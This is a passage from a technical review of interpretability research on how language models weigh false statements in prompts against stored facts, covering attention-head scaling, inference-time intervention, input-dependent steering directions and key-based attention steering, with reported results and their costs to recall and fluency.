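In the first row, zeroing only the attention to the false word left 65 true answers out of 10,000, the same 0.65% that Ortu and colleagues report for removing both heads. Either they removed the heads by making this same edit, or nothing else the heads do affects these answers.

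The edit works for all three wordings, but at $\alpha = 100$ the model mostly produces words that are neither the true nor the false answer. Changing only the first sentence, without the edit, raises the share of true answers from 4.1% to 21.9%, probably because the model has less of a pattern to copy.

Campregher and colleagues also added a control that the original study lacked, applying the edit to four random selections of heads in the same layers of GPT-2. For $\alpha$ up to 10, the model mostly kept giving the false answer. The result therefore depends on which heads they edit, although four selections are too few for a strong statistical test.

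The second group, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), also reproduced the main findings in both models in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, but found a flaw in the data. The original prompts were supposed to cover only facts that each model completed correctly without the false statement. Pythia did so for 9,137 of the 10,000 prompts, but GPT-2 for only 5,179. Without the false statement, GPT-2 would have been right about 52% of the time, close to the 50% it reached after the edit. However, the edit did not simply restore the model's normal answers, since on 6,098 prompts that GPT-2 did complete correctly without the false statement, the edited model gave the true answer only 45% of the time.

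The effect was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Dotsinski and colleagues switched off the one head that clearly favoured the false answer and, separately, multiplied the attention of the two heads that most favoured the true one. Each edit raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The influence may be spread over more heads in this model, or direct logit attribution may have missed important heads that act through later layers.

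They also replaced the second sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". With this change alone, GPT-2 gave true answers 49.8% of the time, about as often as it had with the original wording and edited heads. The two sets of prompts are not identical, but rewording the prompt is evidently a reasonable first step for getting more true answers.

### Whether the heads carry facts

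Strengthening the two GPT-2 heads should help the model recall facts if the heads carry facts, but should make it less likely to repeat what the prompt states, true or false, if they suppress copying. To test this, Campregher and colleagues put the true answer in the first sentence, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by", so that the model only had to repeat it. GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 90% of the time with $\alpha = 5$ and less than 70% with $\alpha = 10$. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at $\alpha = 10$, and mostly wrote "the" or "also" when it missed the answer. The heads thus oppose copying in general, which agrees with earlier research, cited by Campregher and colleagues, on one of the two GPT-2 heads.

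A second test examined where the true answers come from. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the subject contains the true answer, as in "Nintendo DS Lite". At $\alpha = 10$, GPT-2 gave the true answer for 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. For another 45% of the prompts without this hint, it gave neither the true nor the false answer, so suppressing the false answer often does not produce the true one. In Pythia-6.9B, the edit raised the share of true answers on prompts without a hint from about 30% to about 40%. This modest gain is the best evidence in these studies that suppressing a false statement can make a stored fact easier to express.

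The hints also affect how the edit performs across topics. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the GPT-2 prompts by subject and found that more than half concerned vehicles or computers, where the maker's name often begins the product's name. After the edit, true answers outnumbered false ones only in these two categories and in internet and telecommunications. When the researchers used questions instead of repeated sentences, the edit cut false answers from 2,171 to 175 out of 4,329, but true answers rose by fewer than 600. About 1,400 answers matched neither the true answer nor the false one.

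The memory head in Pythia-1.4b might also suppress copying. Yu and colleagues argue that it carries geographical knowledge, because it writes mainly along directions associated with places, such as "Greece" and "Athens". They found these directions with a singular value decomposition, which splits the head's combined value and output matrix into pairs of input and output directions. Reversing both directions in a pair leaves the matrix unchanged, so the decomposition can't show whether the head promotes or suppresses these places. The logit difference is also ambiguous, since raising the logit for "Warsaw" and lowering the logit for "London" have the same effect on it.

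Two of the results fit well with the idea that the head suppresses copying. Multiplying such a head by a negative number would encourage copying, and the edited model did begin to repeat the false sentence. Amplifying the head would remove some copied answers without supplying the right ones. Strengthening the memory head after a true statement about Poland would test this explanation. If "Warsaw" became less likely, the head would be suppressing copied names rather than supplying stored ones.

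### Inference-time intervention

Scaling a head only changes the strength of what it already writes. Inference-time intervention, a 2023 method, instead adds a vector intended to make answers more truthful. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as follows.

1. Run the model on questions with true and false answers, and record each head's output before the output projection, at the last token.
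2. For each head, train a linear classifier to distinguish the true answers from the false ones, and measure its accuracy on examples that it has not seen.
3. Choose the heads with the most accurate classifiers. Many heads score close to 50%, which is chance, so a direction from them would be mostly noise.
4. In each chosen head, subtract the average output for false answers from the average for true ones, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction $u_h$.
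5. While the model writes its answer, add $u_h$ to the head's output, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$ and by the standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of that head's outputs.

In the notation for head outputs, the attention layer then writes

$$a = \sum_h \big(o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,u_h\big)\,W_O^h$$

with $\alpha$ set to zero for all other heads. The factor $\sigma_h$ adapts the dose to each head, since a shift that barely matters in a head with widely varying outputs could overwhelm one whose outputs are nearly constant.

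Adding the vector to the head output has the same effect as adding $u_h$, with the same scaling, to every value the head reads, because the attention weights sum to one. The vector is the same for every question, so it contains nothing specific to France or Poland and cannot supply a missing capital. It can only change how later layers use the information they receive, for example by making the model more cautious or less likely to repeat a popular misconception.

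A classifier's accuracy is also weak evidence for choosing a head, because it shows that the head's output differs between true and false answers, not that the model uses the difference. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a survey of 116 works, Huang (2026) recommends three checks on such directions: statements with their labels reversed, paraphrases that keep the fact, and random directions of the same size.

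### The cost in recall and fluency

Gema and colleagues compared inference-time intervention with other methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, so its effects on truthfulness and recall can be compared. They tested truthfulness with MC1, a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA scored by how often the model gives the true option the highest probability. They tested recall by asking the model TriviaQA and PopQA questions without giving it documents.

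| Test | Without intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 39.41 | 43.70 |
| TriviaQA | 56.58 | 48.41 |
| PopQA | 26.64 | 15.63 |

The gain on TruthfulQA is about 35 of its 817 questions. The loss on TriviaQA is almost twice as large in percentage points and leaves the model close to the 47.04% it scored with 100 random heads masked. On PopQA the loss is 11 points, or 5.5 if the preprint's other baseline of 21.10 is correct. The intervention, which was meant to increase truthfulness, made this model answer fewer factual questions correctly.

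The comparison does not show why. The added vector might interfere with the heads that retrieve facts, make the model refuse to answer more often, or damage the model more generally. Adding random vectors of the same length to the same heads would help identify general damage, and counting refusals separately would test whether the model refuses more often.

Huang reports direct evidence that the method reduced fluency in an older model, LLaMA-7B. The method raised the share of TruthfulQA answers judged both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%, but it also raised the model's cross-entropy on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.41. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity, so perplexity rose from about 8.7 to 11.1, or 28%. The model remained usable but was clearly worse at predicting text unrelated to the task.

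### Directions that depend on the input

Such drawbacks may arise because a single direction does not suit every question. Wang and colleagues therefore prepare several directions for each head. They divide the head's outputs for true answers into two to six clusters, do the same for false answers, and pair the clusters so that the directions from false to true are as nearly parallel as possible. At each generated token, one version of the method, "nearest-cluster", uses the direction that belongs to the closest cluster. The other, "min-perp", uses the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the head's current output, to disturb the existing content as little as possible. Taken literally, this rule would also accept a direction pointing directly against the current output, which would disturb the content considerably.

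They tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, using half the questions to find the directions and the other half for evaluation. They used two trained models to judge whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The table gives the combined score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | No steering | Single direction | Min-perp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.785 |
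| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.572 |

Min-perp raised the score in all six models, whereas the single direction lowered it in both Llama models. On average, min-perp improved the score by 34.2% relative to the unsteered model, compared with 16.2% for the single direction. Without the smallest Gemma model, whose score doubled, the average improvement from min-perp would be about 20%. The single direction was slightly better than min-perp in Mistral and the larger Gemma model.

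Much of the improvement comes from models answering more questions. In Llama 2 7B, the share of answers judged true hardly changed under min-perp (93.7% to 92.9%), while refusals fell from 36.5% to 8.1%. This makes the model more useful, but does not show that it recalls more facts. Wang and colleagues write that the single direction pushed Llama 2 towards refusal, but in their results refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6%, although uninformative answers of all kinds rose from 37.0% to 45.1%.

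The main experiments on the new version include no test of recall such as TriviaQA, no measurement of perplexity, and no comparison with random directions of equal size. The new version may therefore have the same drawbacks found in the original method. A simple control would choose one of the prepared directions at random for each token. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from having several directions, and matching them to the input would be unnecessary.

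### Directing attention through keys

Steering can also disturb attention unintentionally. A vector added to the residual stream changes the queries in later layers. If it changes a query by $\delta q$, the gap between the scores of tokens $j$ and $l$ changes by

$$\frac{\delta q \cdot (k_j - k_l)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The attention pattern stays the same only if $\delta q$ is orthogonal to the differences between keys. Huang describes SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections), which estimates the query directions along which these differences are most likely to alter attention and restricts the steering vector in those directions. This should protect the model's ability to find information in the prompt, though the vector can still change what the feed-forward layers do.

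A researcher can use the same formula in reverse to redirect attention to a token by moving its key in the query's direction. To raise the token from 10% to 50% of a head's attention, its score has to increase by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. With 128 entries per key and a query of length 12, the key has to move by about 2.1 in exactly the query's direction. The edited key stays in the key-value cache, so it also affects how much later tokens attend to this one. Their queries may point in other directions, so the edit may increase their attention less or even reduce it.

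Such an edit can help a model that overlooks a sentence in its prompt, but like any change to a key, it cannot add content. It also makes a false sentence as easy to find as a true one, so Huang recommends that tests of grounded answers keep the passage fixed and include cases where the emphasised passage is wrong. For parametric recall, the corresponding test would strengthen the key of "France" and, separately, the key of another word that receives equal attention. "Paris" should gain more from the first edit if the value of "France" already carries the answer.
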